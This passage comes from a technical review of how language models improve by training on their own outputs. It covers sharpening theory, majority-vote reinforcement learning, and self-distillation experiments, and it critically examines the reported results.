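SFT-Sharpening can only keep an answer that turns up among the samples. If the favorite answer has probability 0.1, 50 samples will include it 99.5% of the time, but if it has probability 0.001, they will include it only 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

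where a lower number means better coverage. A few hard prompts can dominate the average. If the favorite has probability 0.5 on 99 prompts and 0.001 on one, the coefficient is about 12, and that one prompt accounts for most of it.

They then prove a lower bound for any algorithm that learns about the starting model only by sampling answers and reading off their probabilities. In the worst case, to lift the favorite above one half on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, the total number of samples $m$ must satisfy

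$$m\gtrsim \frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,\big(1+\log(C/\epsilon)\big)},$$

where $C$ limits the coverage coefficient, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could choose among, and $\gtrsim$ ignores constant factors. SFT-Sharpening matches this bound up to logarithmic factors when $\delta$ is fixed, provided that the model class can represent the best-of-$N$ distribution. A variant that draws more samples for harder prompts does better, with a cost that grows as $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

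Taken literally, the coverage requirement is severe for long texts. If a model gives each token of its most probable 100-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Huang and colleagues therefore also prove versions of their result in which the model only has to reach answers close to the most probable one, which requires much less coverage.

Exploration can reduce the dependence on coverage. A version of RLHF-Sharpening adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers, so training does not have to wait for the starting model to produce its highest-scoring answer by chance. The number of samples needed then depends on how much can be inferred about some answers' scores from the scores of others. In a simple class of models with $d$ features per answer, this number grows as a power of $d$, whereas SFT-Sharpening can need exponentially many samples.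 The guarantee requires a clear margin between the highest-scoring answer and the next. Huang and colleagues also admit that the example is artificial, since anyone who knew the simple model's parameters could sharpen it by rescaling them. Exploration changes only which answers the algorithm tries. The scores still come from the model itself, so training will not favor a correct answer that the model scores poorly.

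### Does the favorite answer tend to be right?

Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models, including four of Microsoft's small Phi models and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, on six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and college science. They drew up to 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. This did better than a single ordinary sample for every model on every task. Each model also did better than greedy decoding on at least one task, but not on all of them. Most of the benefit came within the first 10 or 20 samples.

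Drawing more samples sometimes made results worse. When the starting model was weak at a task, its probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were correct. Log probability also favors short answers, since every extra token lowers the total. On grade-school math, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct lost accuracy because the selected answers skipped the reasoning. Dividing the log probability by length, or choosing the most common final answer, generally gave larger gains.

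Two other findings are weaker than they look. Correct answers had higher log probabilities than incorrect ones in every combination the researchers plotted, but those plots pool all the questions. The gap could therefore come from easy questions, which can produce answers that are both confident and correct, whereas sharpening requires the correct answer to score higher than wrong answers *to the same question*. The researchers also report that 50 samples almost always included a correct answer, but several of the tasks were yes-or-no or multiple-choice, where 50 random guesses would do the same.

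The researchers tested SFT-Sharpening on four combinations of model and task where best-of-50 had looked promising. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19.2% on MATH (competition problems), 12.5% on the logic questions and 1.8% on grade-school math. Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH rose by 8.9%, with an uncertainty of 5.6. These are relative increases, so a 19.2% rise from an accuracy of 50% would be just under 10 percentage points. They are also best-case figures, since the researchers searched over training settings and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

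In a newer test, Tomihari and Sato separated the effect of training from the effect of sampling. They drew answers to 500 MATH problems from the power distribution of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with $\alpha=4$, fine-tuned the model on those answers, and measured its accuracy on 500 other problems.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.8% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
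| After training | 64.3% | 72.2% | Not reported |

With ordinary sampling, training added 13.5 points. But sampling the untrained model at a low temperature added more than that, and the untrained model's best result is within a point of the trained model's best. Power sampling is slow, so matching it with ordinary token-by-token generation is useful, though mostly because it saves computation. As a control, Tomihari and Sato applied power sampling to a model with random parameters. The answers became more probable under that model, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

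### When more sharpening helps and when it harms

The power distribution gives an exact condition for a single prompt. Let $P(\alpha)$ be the chance of a correct answer after sharpening with exponent $\alpha$. Tomihari and Sato show that its rate of change equals the covariance between correctness and self-reward. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, rewrite this as

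$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha}=P(\alpha)\,\big(1-P(\alpha)\big)\,\delta(\alpha),$$

where $\delta(\alpha)$ is here the average log probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones. If correct answers are on average more probable, a little more sharpening helps, and if they are less probable, it hurts. As with filtering, the factor $P(1-P)$ leaves little to gain on a prompt that the model nearly always gets right, though it slows any harm there too.

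Sharpening can also help at first and then hurt. Suppose a model has two correct answers with probability 0.25 each, one wrong answer with probability 0.3, and 20 other wrong answers with probability 0.01 each. It starts at 50% accuracy. Squaring the probabilities suppresses the scattered errors and raises accuracy to 58%. Accuracy then falls to 49% at $\alpha=4$ and 10% at $\alpha=16$, because the most probable answer is wrong.

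Xiao and colleagues saw such differences between real problems when they sampled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 MATH problems with exponents from 1 to 16. Accuracy was highest at 16 on one problem, had already reached 100% at 2 on another, and peaked in between on others. With the best single exponent for all the problems, 2, accuracy was on average 13 points lower than with the best exponent for each problem.

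In their tests, power sampling with $\alpha=4$ raised DeepSeek-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH test from 36.2% to 42.4%. On the version that DeepSeek had trained further with reinforcement learning, it raised accuracy only from 49.2% to 49.4%. This fits the argument that self-training has less to offer once a model is good. Choosing the exponent separately for each problem brought the further-trained model to 54.9%, but that procedure also takes a vote among several samples, so the gain may not come entirely from sharpening.

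### Why majority-vote training settles on the first majority

A vote counts final answers rather than whole texts. In the example above, if the two correct texts give the same final answer and the wrong ones all give different answers, the correct answer wins with 50% of the vote against 30% for its nearest rival, even though the most probable text is wrong.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what happens when a model trains on such votes repeatedly. In each round the model writes several solutions to a problem. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer agrees with the majority (in practice, the most common answer, even if its share is below half) and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is the current probability of the majority answer, the optimum of the RLHF objective with this reward is

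$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.72. A majority answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. If that answer is right, the model's accuracy on the problem rises with it. If it is wrong, a correct answer that started at 0.35 falls to 0.04 over the same three rounds.

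The increases compound because each round uses the latest model as its reference. If the KL penalty were always measured against the original model and the majority stayed the same, the optimum would remain at 0.64 however long training went on.

He et al. prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same throughout and each update covers at least some fixed share of the distance to the optimum. The main text replaces the second condition with a weaker one, that $p$ rises in every round. This is not enough, because a probability can keep rising and still level off at 0.5. In the limit, the model gives only the majority answer but keeps its original mix of ways to reach it, so the final answers lose variety but the wording need not become uniform.

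As a check, the researchers trained on each of four MATH problems separately, with 1,024 samples per round. The most common answer to each problem stayed the same, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% after 50 steps.

With fewer samples, a majority vote is less certain to match the answer the model is most likely to give. For a problem with two possible answers, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a vote among $m$ samples fails to match that answer with probability at most $e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$, where $\rho$ is the chance that one sample is correct. At $\rho=0.6$, this bound is 85% for eight samples, which guarantees very little, and about one in a billion for 1,024. The bound is the same at $\rho=0.4$, but there the more likely answer is wrong, so extra samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.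 *PowerFlow* (2026) avoids assuming a stable vote by using the average reward over all possible samples. Training still converges to one answer if every answer starts with some probability and one is more probable than the rest.

These theorems treat each problem separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that at step 20 of a majority-vote run, the majority was correct on only 35% of prompts, yet the votes produced 98% of the component of the update that the true answers would have given. Votes from the frozen starting model were correct almost as often (33%) but produced only 63% of that component. Because the parameters are shared, a wrong vote can entrench an error on its own problem while the batch as a whole still moves the model in a useful direction. He et al. also saw models improve on other problems after training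 on wrong majorities, although their longer runs on large datasets eventually collapsed.

### What the guarantees for repeated self-rewarding promise

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, present what looks like a more hopeful theorem. In their setting, the model samples pairs of answers in each round, scores them by its current log probabilities, trains on the score differences and starts again. They define $\kappa_0$ as the coverage coefficient of the starting model and show that a single round can fail when $\kappa_0$ is large compared with the number of examples $n$. After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its own favorite answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

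$$\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-(T-1)/2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The term $B_T$, the only one that depends on $\kappa_0$, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

The result needs a model class that contains the optimum of each update. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the most likely answer has probability at least $c$ and leads the second most likely by a margin $\gamma$ in log probability. The minimum probability $c$ applies to the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The sum $A+B_T$ is then at most $2/\sqrt c$ after one round and at least $1/\sqrt c$ after any number of rounds. For a given $c$, more rounds can therefore improve the bound by at most a factor of two. The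 theorem is meant to show that repetition overcomes a poor start, but its assumptions already rule out most of that poor start.

Fu and colleagues' theorem does not conflict with that of He and colleagues. Fu and colleagues count a round as successful when the model becomes confident in its own favorite answer, right or wrong. A model that gives 90% of its probability to a false answer on every prompt would have a $\kappa_0$ of 1.1, close to the ideal value of 1. Both theorems describe growing confidence, and the main difference is the term used for it. The bound contains no measure of correctness, so it does not support Fu and colleagues' suggestion that their result protects against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

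*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) offers an older explanation of gains from self-training that does not involve sharpening. It studies a simple model that fits a curve to labeled data and then repeatedly refits it to its own predictions. Each round reduces the number of basic shapes available to build the curve. A few rounds can remove noise that the model had fitted, but further rounds remove real patterns too. The gain depends on noise in the original labels, and the result is about curve fitting, so it offers at most an analogy for language models.

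### Confidence, correctness and preference

In theory, language models should gain most on problems that they get right some of the time and where their errors are scattered. An example is a sum that a model gets right in 40% of its attempts, with a different slip in each of the others. Questions that invite a popular misconception are poor candidates because the wrong answers agree with each other. In the landlord example, if replies were grouped for voting into those that give a firm deadline and those that ask where the user lives, two idealized rounds with $\beta=1$ would raise the share of overconfident, firm-deadline replies from 70% to 86% and then 95%.

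A developer can find out in advance which case is more common by taking a few hundred problems with known answers and comparing the probabilities the model gives to right and wrong answers to each problem. This requires some correctness labels, from people or an answer key, but the developer uses them to decide whether to self-train and doesn't need one for every training example.

Sharpening cannot supply a preference that the model lacks. If a company wants plain paragraphs but its model is equally likely to write paragraphs or bullet points, the first batch will contain slightly more of one style by chance. Later rounds will amplify that difference until the model consistently uses that style, whether or not it is the one the company wants. If the model favours bullet points from the start, sharpening will reliably produce bullet points.

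## Experiments with one round of training on the model's own answers

School mathematics is a good candidate for sharpening because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. Huang, Gu and colleagues ran an early test in 2022, when models had far less post-training than they do now. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, they gave PaLM-540B, a pretrained Google model, questions from several training sets without the answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each question at temperature 0.7. The researchers kept every solution whose final answer matched the most common one, whether or not it was correct, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions.

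| PaLM-540B on GSM8K | One solution | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| After training | 73.5% | 82.1% |

After training, a single solution was almost as accurate as a vote had been before, so training gave the model most of the benefit of voting. Voting accuracy also rose by 7.7 points. Sampling more solutions for the vote from the original model would not have achieved this, because its voting accuracy had nearly leveled off by 15 samples. When the researchers trained the model on the final answers alone, without the written reasoning, single-solution accuracy reached only 61.6%.

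People still supplied the questions and eight worked examples for the prompt. When PaLM wrote its own practice questions, starting from ten real ones, single-solution accuracy rose to 66.2%. *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later reported gains in mathematics for a model that wrote all the questions itself and answered them by majority vote. PaLM had a lot of room to improve, though. Two papers from 2026 examine whether models that have already been through modern post-training can also improve this way, and they reach different conclusions about whether the answers need checking first.

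### One unchecked answer per problem

In the simplest version, published by Zhang and colleagues at Apple in April 2026, a model trained on one unchecked solution of its own to each competitive programming problem. The method, called simple self-distillation, is unusual only in how it samples the solutions, and unlike some other forms of self-distillation, it doesn't show the model a reference solution. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the researchers used a temperature of 1.6, which flattens the token probabilities, and two cutoffs. Top-k kept only the 20 most likely tokens, and top-p kept the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8.

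They tested six models on the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6. "Thinking" models write out long reasoning before they answer, while "instruct" models answer more directly. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out long reasoning at the setting used here. The last column shows the gain with one attempt divided by the original failure rate.

| Model | One attempt (pass@1) | Hard problems, one attempt | Five attempts (pass@5) | Failures removed |
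|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2% | 0.0 → 1.6% | 23.0 → 24.0% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5% | 10.5 → 16.2% | 41.0 → 56.8% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3% | 18.3 → 33.6% | 53.5 → 71.6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8% | 29.7 → 33.8% | 67.5 → 71.4% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2% | 41.5 → 46.7% | 76.7 → 80.2% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4% | 57.8 → 59.5% | 86.1 → 88.0% | 17% |

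The overall gain of 5.3 points in the last row, for GPT-OSS-20B, cannot be right. The model gained 3.3 points on easy problems, lost 0.8 on medium ones and gained 1.7 on hard ones, so its average gain cannot exceed 3.3. The other models' scores imply a mix of about 31 easy, 39 medium and 61 hard problems, which would make the overall gain about 1.3 points. With the same mix, Qwen3-30B-Thinking's gain would be about 3.5 points instead of 2.1. The other four rows are consistent with this mix.

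Training raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score by 6.5 points on easy problems, 14.2 on medium ones and 15.3 on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method helps most on harder problems. The gains in points support this, but the model failed few easy problems before training, so it had less room to improve on them. Training removed 42% of its failures on easy problems, 27% on medium ones and 19% on hard ones.

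All four Qwen models gained more with five attempts (pass@5) than with one, and on hard problems Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. Simple sharpening does not predict this, because training that only made a model repeat its most likely solution would have made five attempts less useful.

Zhang and colleagues tried many temperatures on the original models to check whether the gains came only from a poor temperature setting before training, as they largely did for the math model that Tomihari and Sato trained on its own power-sampled answers. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%, so the trained model was still 11.8 points ahead of the best setting. The lead was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. They give no such comparison for Llama or GPT-OSS, and they tested both with tighter sampling cutoffs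 after training than before, so part of those two gains may come from the sampling settings.

The researchers also explored settings on LiveCodeBench v6 itself, so the results there may be inflated. On the 374 older problems of version 5, Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained a smaller but still substantial 8.5 points.

Outside competitive programming, the 30B models stayed within about two points of their original scores, but the smaller models were less stable. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on shell scripting. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, because it often wrote a code block instead of a number, without being told to use code. The training loop had no way to detect this.

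### Positions that need precision and positions that need variety

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock," there is essentially one good continuation, such as the value that has to follow `if n ==`, and any other token is likely to break the program. At a "fork," several continuations are reasonable, such as opening a function with a loop or with a recursive call, and a solver benefits from trying different ones. Because the whole program is sampled at one temperature, a setting low enough to avoid mistakes at locks makes the model choose the same branch at every fork, and raising it to get more variety brings the mistakes back.

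Training on altered samples can treat the two differently. Let $p(v)$ be the model's probability for token $v$ and $q(v)$ its probability after the temperature and cutoffs have been applied. At the start of training, the average push on the token's raw score is

$$q(v)-p(v).$$

This is zero at temperature 1 with no cutoffs, as before, but changing the temperature or adding a cutoff makes it nonzero.

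At a lock where the right token has a probability of 99% and ten wrong ones have 0.1% each, sampling at temperature 1.6 with top-p at 0.8 keeps only the right token. Its training target is therefore 100%, and training pushes all ten wrong tokens down. At a fork with three good tokens at 50%, 30% and 18% and ten bad ones at 0.2% each, the same settings remove the bad tokens and keep the good ones at about 44%, 32% and 23%. The targets thus concentrate probability on one token at the lock and spread it more evenly among the good tokens at the fork, without anyone labeling which position is which.

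This doesn't work at every position. If the right token at a lock has only 90% probability and ten wrong ones have 1% each, sampling at temperature 1.6 flattens the distribution enough that five of the wrong tokens pass the cutoff, and the total probability of a wrong token rises from 10% to about 23%. So the method depends on the model already being confident at locks.

The researchers illustrated the idea with an artificial task in which success requires getting through one fork and three locks. The highest success rate across temperatures rose from 8.3% before training, at a temperature of 0.64, to 13.8% after, at 2.09. They set the probabilities by hand, so this shows that the mechanism could work, but not that it operates in real models. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they found that training moved probability toward the top-ranked tokens, and that raising the temperature afterwards left more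 tokens with a meaningful chance of being sampled than it had in the original model. Both findings fit the account, but they are indirect evidence because the measurements do not separate locks from forks.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that no decoding rule on the original model could match the trained one, because a decoder applies the same temperature and cutoffs everywhere. But their proof covers only decoders that apply each operation once. A decoder could instead apply the training settings to each token's probabilities and then apply the test settings to the result. This would imitate, without any training, a model that had learned its targets perfectly. Until someone tries this, it is unclear how much of the 11.8-point lead requires training.

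### Training on near-gibberish

If the sampling is what matters, the solutions should not have to be correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2.0 with no cutoffs. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many of the rest started as plausible Python but turned into a mixture of languages.

Training on this material still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. Those are the best results from 100 combinations of training checkpoint and test temperature, but 62 combinations beat the original model. The trained model needed cutoffs at test time and did worse than the original at a test temperature of 1.3. The model could hardly have learned better programming from these texts, so the gain must have come from the change in its token probabilities.

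The lock-and-fork account does not fully explain the result. Without cutoffs, a perfectly fitted model behaves like the original at a different temperature, because the training and test temperatures multiply. The best result came from a test temperature of 0.9, so the original model should have done equally well at $2.0\times0.9=1.8$ with the same test cutoffs, but its best score in the temperature sweep was 43.5%. Either the sweep missed the right settings or the trained model learned something other than its exact targets, perhaps because it stopped well short of fitting them.

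In a wider search with shorter training runs, the best run with training cutoffs scored 49.7%, higher than any run without them. Training cutoffs therefore help but are not essential.

### Answers that pass three self-checks

In May 2026, Lee and Liang, at Stanford, reached a different conclusion about unchecked answers. Their method, *Self-Verified Distillation*, has the model write $n$ solutions to each question and check every one in three stages:

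1. The model reads only the solution, guesses what question it answers, and compares the guess with the real question.
2. It looks for errors of fact, arithmetic or logic.
3. It works out its own view of the problem and decides whether the solution is complete and correct.

The model repeats each stage $v$ times, and a solution must pass every time. With the main settings, $n=8$ and $v=5$, one question can take 160 judging calls. For each question, training uses the first solution that passes. The model gets no answer key and cannot run code.

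The table gives the average starting score and the gain on two held-out tests per subject: AIME 2026 and another mathematics contest, two sets of expert-level science and general academic questions, and two LiveCodeBench releases.

| Starting model | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.2% (+3.2) | 14.5% (+4.4) | 9.6% (+2.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.3% (+8.4) | 29.7% (+5.6) | 41.3% (+4.2) |
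| Qwen3-8B | 52.2% (+4.6) | 34.9% (+2.7) | 35.5% (+5.0) |

The abstract gives larger numbers for the 4B model, such as 16.7 points in mathematics, because each is the sum of the gains on the two tests.

These results are noisy. With eight solutions per question, the 4B model gained 1.7 points on AIME 2026 when each check ran once, 1.7 when it ran three times and 10.0 when it ran five times. If stricter checking had caused the improvement, the gains would probably have grown more gradually. In science, the settings that did best on the validation tests, $n=4$ and $v=1$, gained only 2.3 points on the held-out tests, while the settings in the table gained 5.6.

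In mathematics, the 4B model gained 2.4 points from training on unfiltered answers, 4.9 from training on answers filtered with a single "is this correct?" prompt, and 8.4 from training on answers filtered with the three-stage check. This is what one would expect if the generation-verification gap depends on how the model checks itself. Lee and Liang also ran the three-stage check at test time on the 4B model before this training. It scored 68.0% on AIME 2026 with up to 168 model calls per problem, while the trained model scored 69.3% with one call per problem.

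In coding, unfiltered training made the 4B model worse.

| Qwen3-4B, average change on held-out tests | Unfiltered answers | Three-stage check ($n=8$, $v=5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +2.4 | +8.4 |
| Science | +3.3 | +5.6 |
| Coding | −1.6 | +4.2 |

Both papers found that training a model on its own unfiltered answers can improve it. Their results conflict on programming, the only subject they both cover.

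### Why unfiltered training helped in one paper and hurt in the other

The two papers differ in almost every setting that could matter. The table compares their 4B models.

| | Simple self-distillation | *Self-Verified Distillation*, unfiltered run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | July 2025 versions of Qwen3-4B, Instruct and Thinking | Original Qwen3-4B |
| Coding questions | About 10,200 competitive programming problems | About 9,200, including code golf (writing the shortest program) |
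| Sampling | Instruct: temperature 1.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.8. Thinking: 1.1, 20, 0.95 | Temperature 0.8, top-p 0.95 |
| Training | Instruct: 2,500 steps. Thinking: 300 steps. Batches of 32 | 4,000 steps, batches of 64 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| Change on LiveCodeBench v6 | Instruct: +7.5. Thinking: +3.3 | −1.1 |

The most obvious possible explanation for the failure in coding is the sampling temperature. A temperature of 0.8 favors the likeliest tokens even where several continuations are reasonable, which by Zhang and colleagues' account should reduce useful variety. But they trained Llama on answers sampled at the same temperature, with a tighter cutoff, and it improved. Lee and Liang's own model also improved in mathematics and science with the sampling settings that failed in coding. A low temperature may have contributed to the failure, but it cannot be sufficient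 to explain it.

The choice of questions is not enough to explain this either, because training on filtered answers to the same coding questions produced gains. However, the filter could have removed answers to the stranger questions, which Lee and Liang do not test. Neither paper tests the other's version of Qwen3-4B, so the effect of the model version is unknown.

Training length looks like a more promising explanation. If each item in a batch is one answer, Zhang and colleagues' Instruct model trained on each answer about eight times, and their Thinking model trained on most answers once. Over its full 4,000 steps, Lee and Liang's recipe would repeat each coding answer about 28 times, at four times the peak learning rate. They had more questions in the other subjects, so each science answer would repeat about ten times and each mathematics answer about five times. Coding has the most repetition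 and is the only subject where unfiltered training did harm. A model trained on a wrong program 28 times may well memorize it. Yet the filtered coding runs had fewer answers and so repeated them even more, and most of those runs improved. Repetition might therefore be harmful mainly when the answers are wrong. The model Lee and Liang report may have trained for fewer than 4,000 steps, because they picked the best checkpoint on a validation test.

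The harm from training on unfiltered answers may also partly reflect ordinary variation between training runs. Without filtering, scores fell by 2.1 points on one test and 1.1 on the other. A lightly filtered run, with $n=4$ and $v=1$, did about as badly, losing 0.3 and 2.3 points on the same tests.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on wrong answers more cleanly in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*. They first trained Qwen3-4B briefly on 300 human-made solutions to programming problems, after which it solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems. The model then wrote eight solutions to each of 1,500 other problems, and the researchers built training sets of 1,300 solutions that differed only in how many tests they passed.

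Training on solutions that passed every test raised accuracy by 5.2 points. Training on valid code that failed at least one test changed accuracy by −0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, although the chance of at least one success in eight attempts fell by 3.2 points. A follow-up experiment varied the share of correct solutions while keeping the problems and the number of solutions fixed, and repeated the training with 23 random seeds.

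| Share of correct solutions | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 75% | 5.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 |
| 100% | 7.4 |

The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions in the training set. Discarding three quarters of the correct solutions did not measurably reduce the gain as long as enough remained to fill the set, but replacing a quarter of the set with wrong solutions reduced it by 1.6 points. This supports the earlier argument that a strict judge can be useful even if it rejects many good answers. However, Zhou and colleagues used program tests as the judge, so their results show the value of accurate filtering but not whether a model can filter accurately on its own.

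They also tried training on nearly unfiltered answers, using the task of building complete video games. A lenient check accepted 887 of 888 attempts from a 14B model. After one round of training on a sample of these attempts, most of which were broken, the model's success rate on new kinds of games went from 8.8% to 8.6%.

Training on unfiltered answers has thus helped in some experiments, hurt in others and made no difference in others. Correct answers are not necessary for a gain, since training on near-gibberish produced one. Unfiltered answers are not generally harmful, since they helped in two of the three subjects Lee and Liang tested and in all of the models Zhang and colleagues tested. Filtering by correctness adds a separate benefit, which Zhou and colleagues measured while holding the number of solutions constant. A developer can therefore gain from altered sampling, from selecting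 better answers, or from both.

These experiments cannot show which setting made Lee and Liang's coding result negative, because sampling, model version and training length all changed together. A direct test would train the original Qwen3-4B on unfiltered answers sampled in both ways, with both training schedules and several random seeds.

### Do gains shrink as the starting model gets stronger?

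Weak models gain less from their own answers than stronger models do, whereas the argument for human labels predicts that they gain more. When Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment with UL2, a much weaker model than PaLM, its single-solution accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 5.4% to 6.1%. Llama-3.1-8B gained less than the Qwen instruct models in Apple's experiment, and Qwen3-0.6B gained less than Qwen3-4B in every subject in Lee and Liang's. Poor coverage would explain at least part of the weaker models' smaller gains.

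Among models with higher starting scores, the pattern is mixed. In Apple's experiments, the instruct models' gains on LiveCodeBench v6 grew with the starting score, from 3.5 to 7.5 to 12.9 points. But on version 5, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 11.4 points and the stronger 30B model gained 8.5. The thinking models started higher and gained less, with Qwen3-30B-Thinking gaining only 0.8 points on version 5. These results seem to support the prediction, but Zhang and colleagues trained the thinking models for 300 steps and the instruct models for 2,500, so less training could also explain the smaller gains.

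Lee and Liang's 8B model gained about half as much as the 4B model in mathematics, where it started slightly higher, and gained more in coding, where it started lower. Both results fit the prediction, since the model with the lower starting score gained more each time. However, the two models were again trained differently, with the 4B model taking twice as many steps at four times the learning rate.

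A model can improve substantially even when its starting score is high. Training raised the accuracy of PaLM's majority vote on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 90.0% to 94.4%, which removed 44% of the errors. On GSM8K, where the majority vote started at 74.4%, training removed 30% of the errors, although the gain in percentage points was larger.

None of these experiments used a model near the current frontier. The best model on LiveCodeBench v6 before this training had 21 billion parameters and scored about 70%. Meta reported earlier that its 405B model gained nothing from training on its own coding data. That result is closer to the case the argument concerns, but Meta did not test the sampling changes that produced Apple's gains.

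## Experiments in which a model teaches itself with extra information

On-policy self-distillation lets a developer train a model on worked solutions without making it copy them. One copy of the model is given the solution to a problem, and the developer trains a second copy, which is given only the problem, to predict the same next tokens as the first. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls the extra material privileged because the finished model will not have it once it is in use. This material can be a solution, a demonstration or feedback such as an error message.

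The extra information in these experiments, such as a worked solution, comes from outside the model. A worked solution contains the right answer and a way to reach it, which is more than a pass-or-fail check provides, so a gain from training with it doesn't show that a model can improve from its own output alone. In one variant, the demonstration is one of the model's own attempts that a checker has marked correct, and the only outside information is the checker's verdict.

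### One model as student and teacher

The version in Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, from January 2026, has four steps:

1. The student reads a problem and writes an attempt.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way.
3. The teacher writes nothing. The developer runs the student's attempt through it and records the probabilities it gives to every possible next token at each position.
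4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The loss averages the difference over the attempt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_v T_n(v)\log\frac{T_n(v)}{S_n(v)}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the attempt, and $T_n(v)$ and $S_n(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$ at position $n$. The inner sum is the KL divergence between the two at that position.

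Suppose the problem asks for the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$, and the student has written "f′(x) =". The student gives "6x" and "3x" (treated here as single tokens) a probability of 50% each. The teacher, which is given the solution, gives them 95% and 5%. The push on each token's raw score is the teacher's probability minus the student's, so "6x" gets +0.45 and "3x" gets −0.45. This happens even if the student went on to write "3x" and got the problem wrong, whereas a filter would have discarded that attempt.

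Simple self-distillation produces a push of the same form, but its target comes from altered sampling settings, whereas here the target comes from the solution. If both copies of the model had the same prompt and settings, their probabilities would match and the push would be zero.

### Results against fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 math problems with solutions. These models can run with thinking on or off. The student wrote its training attempts with thinking off, and the teacher scored them with thinking on. The final tests also had thinking on.

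The researchers compared the method with SFT on the same solutions and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at a problem and rewards each relative to the group's average. The table gives average accuracy on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 contests.

| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO, best | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
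| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The last column takes the best checkpoint for each contest separately, so no single checkpoint achieved those averages. At step 100, only the smallest model had a clear gain. The 4B and 8B models gained 0.2 and 1.6 points, which could be chance with 30 problems per contest and 12 attempts at each.

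Supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions made every model worse. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' concise style, which shortened the models' reasoning. Self-distillation avoided the decline by using the solutions only as context for the teacher.

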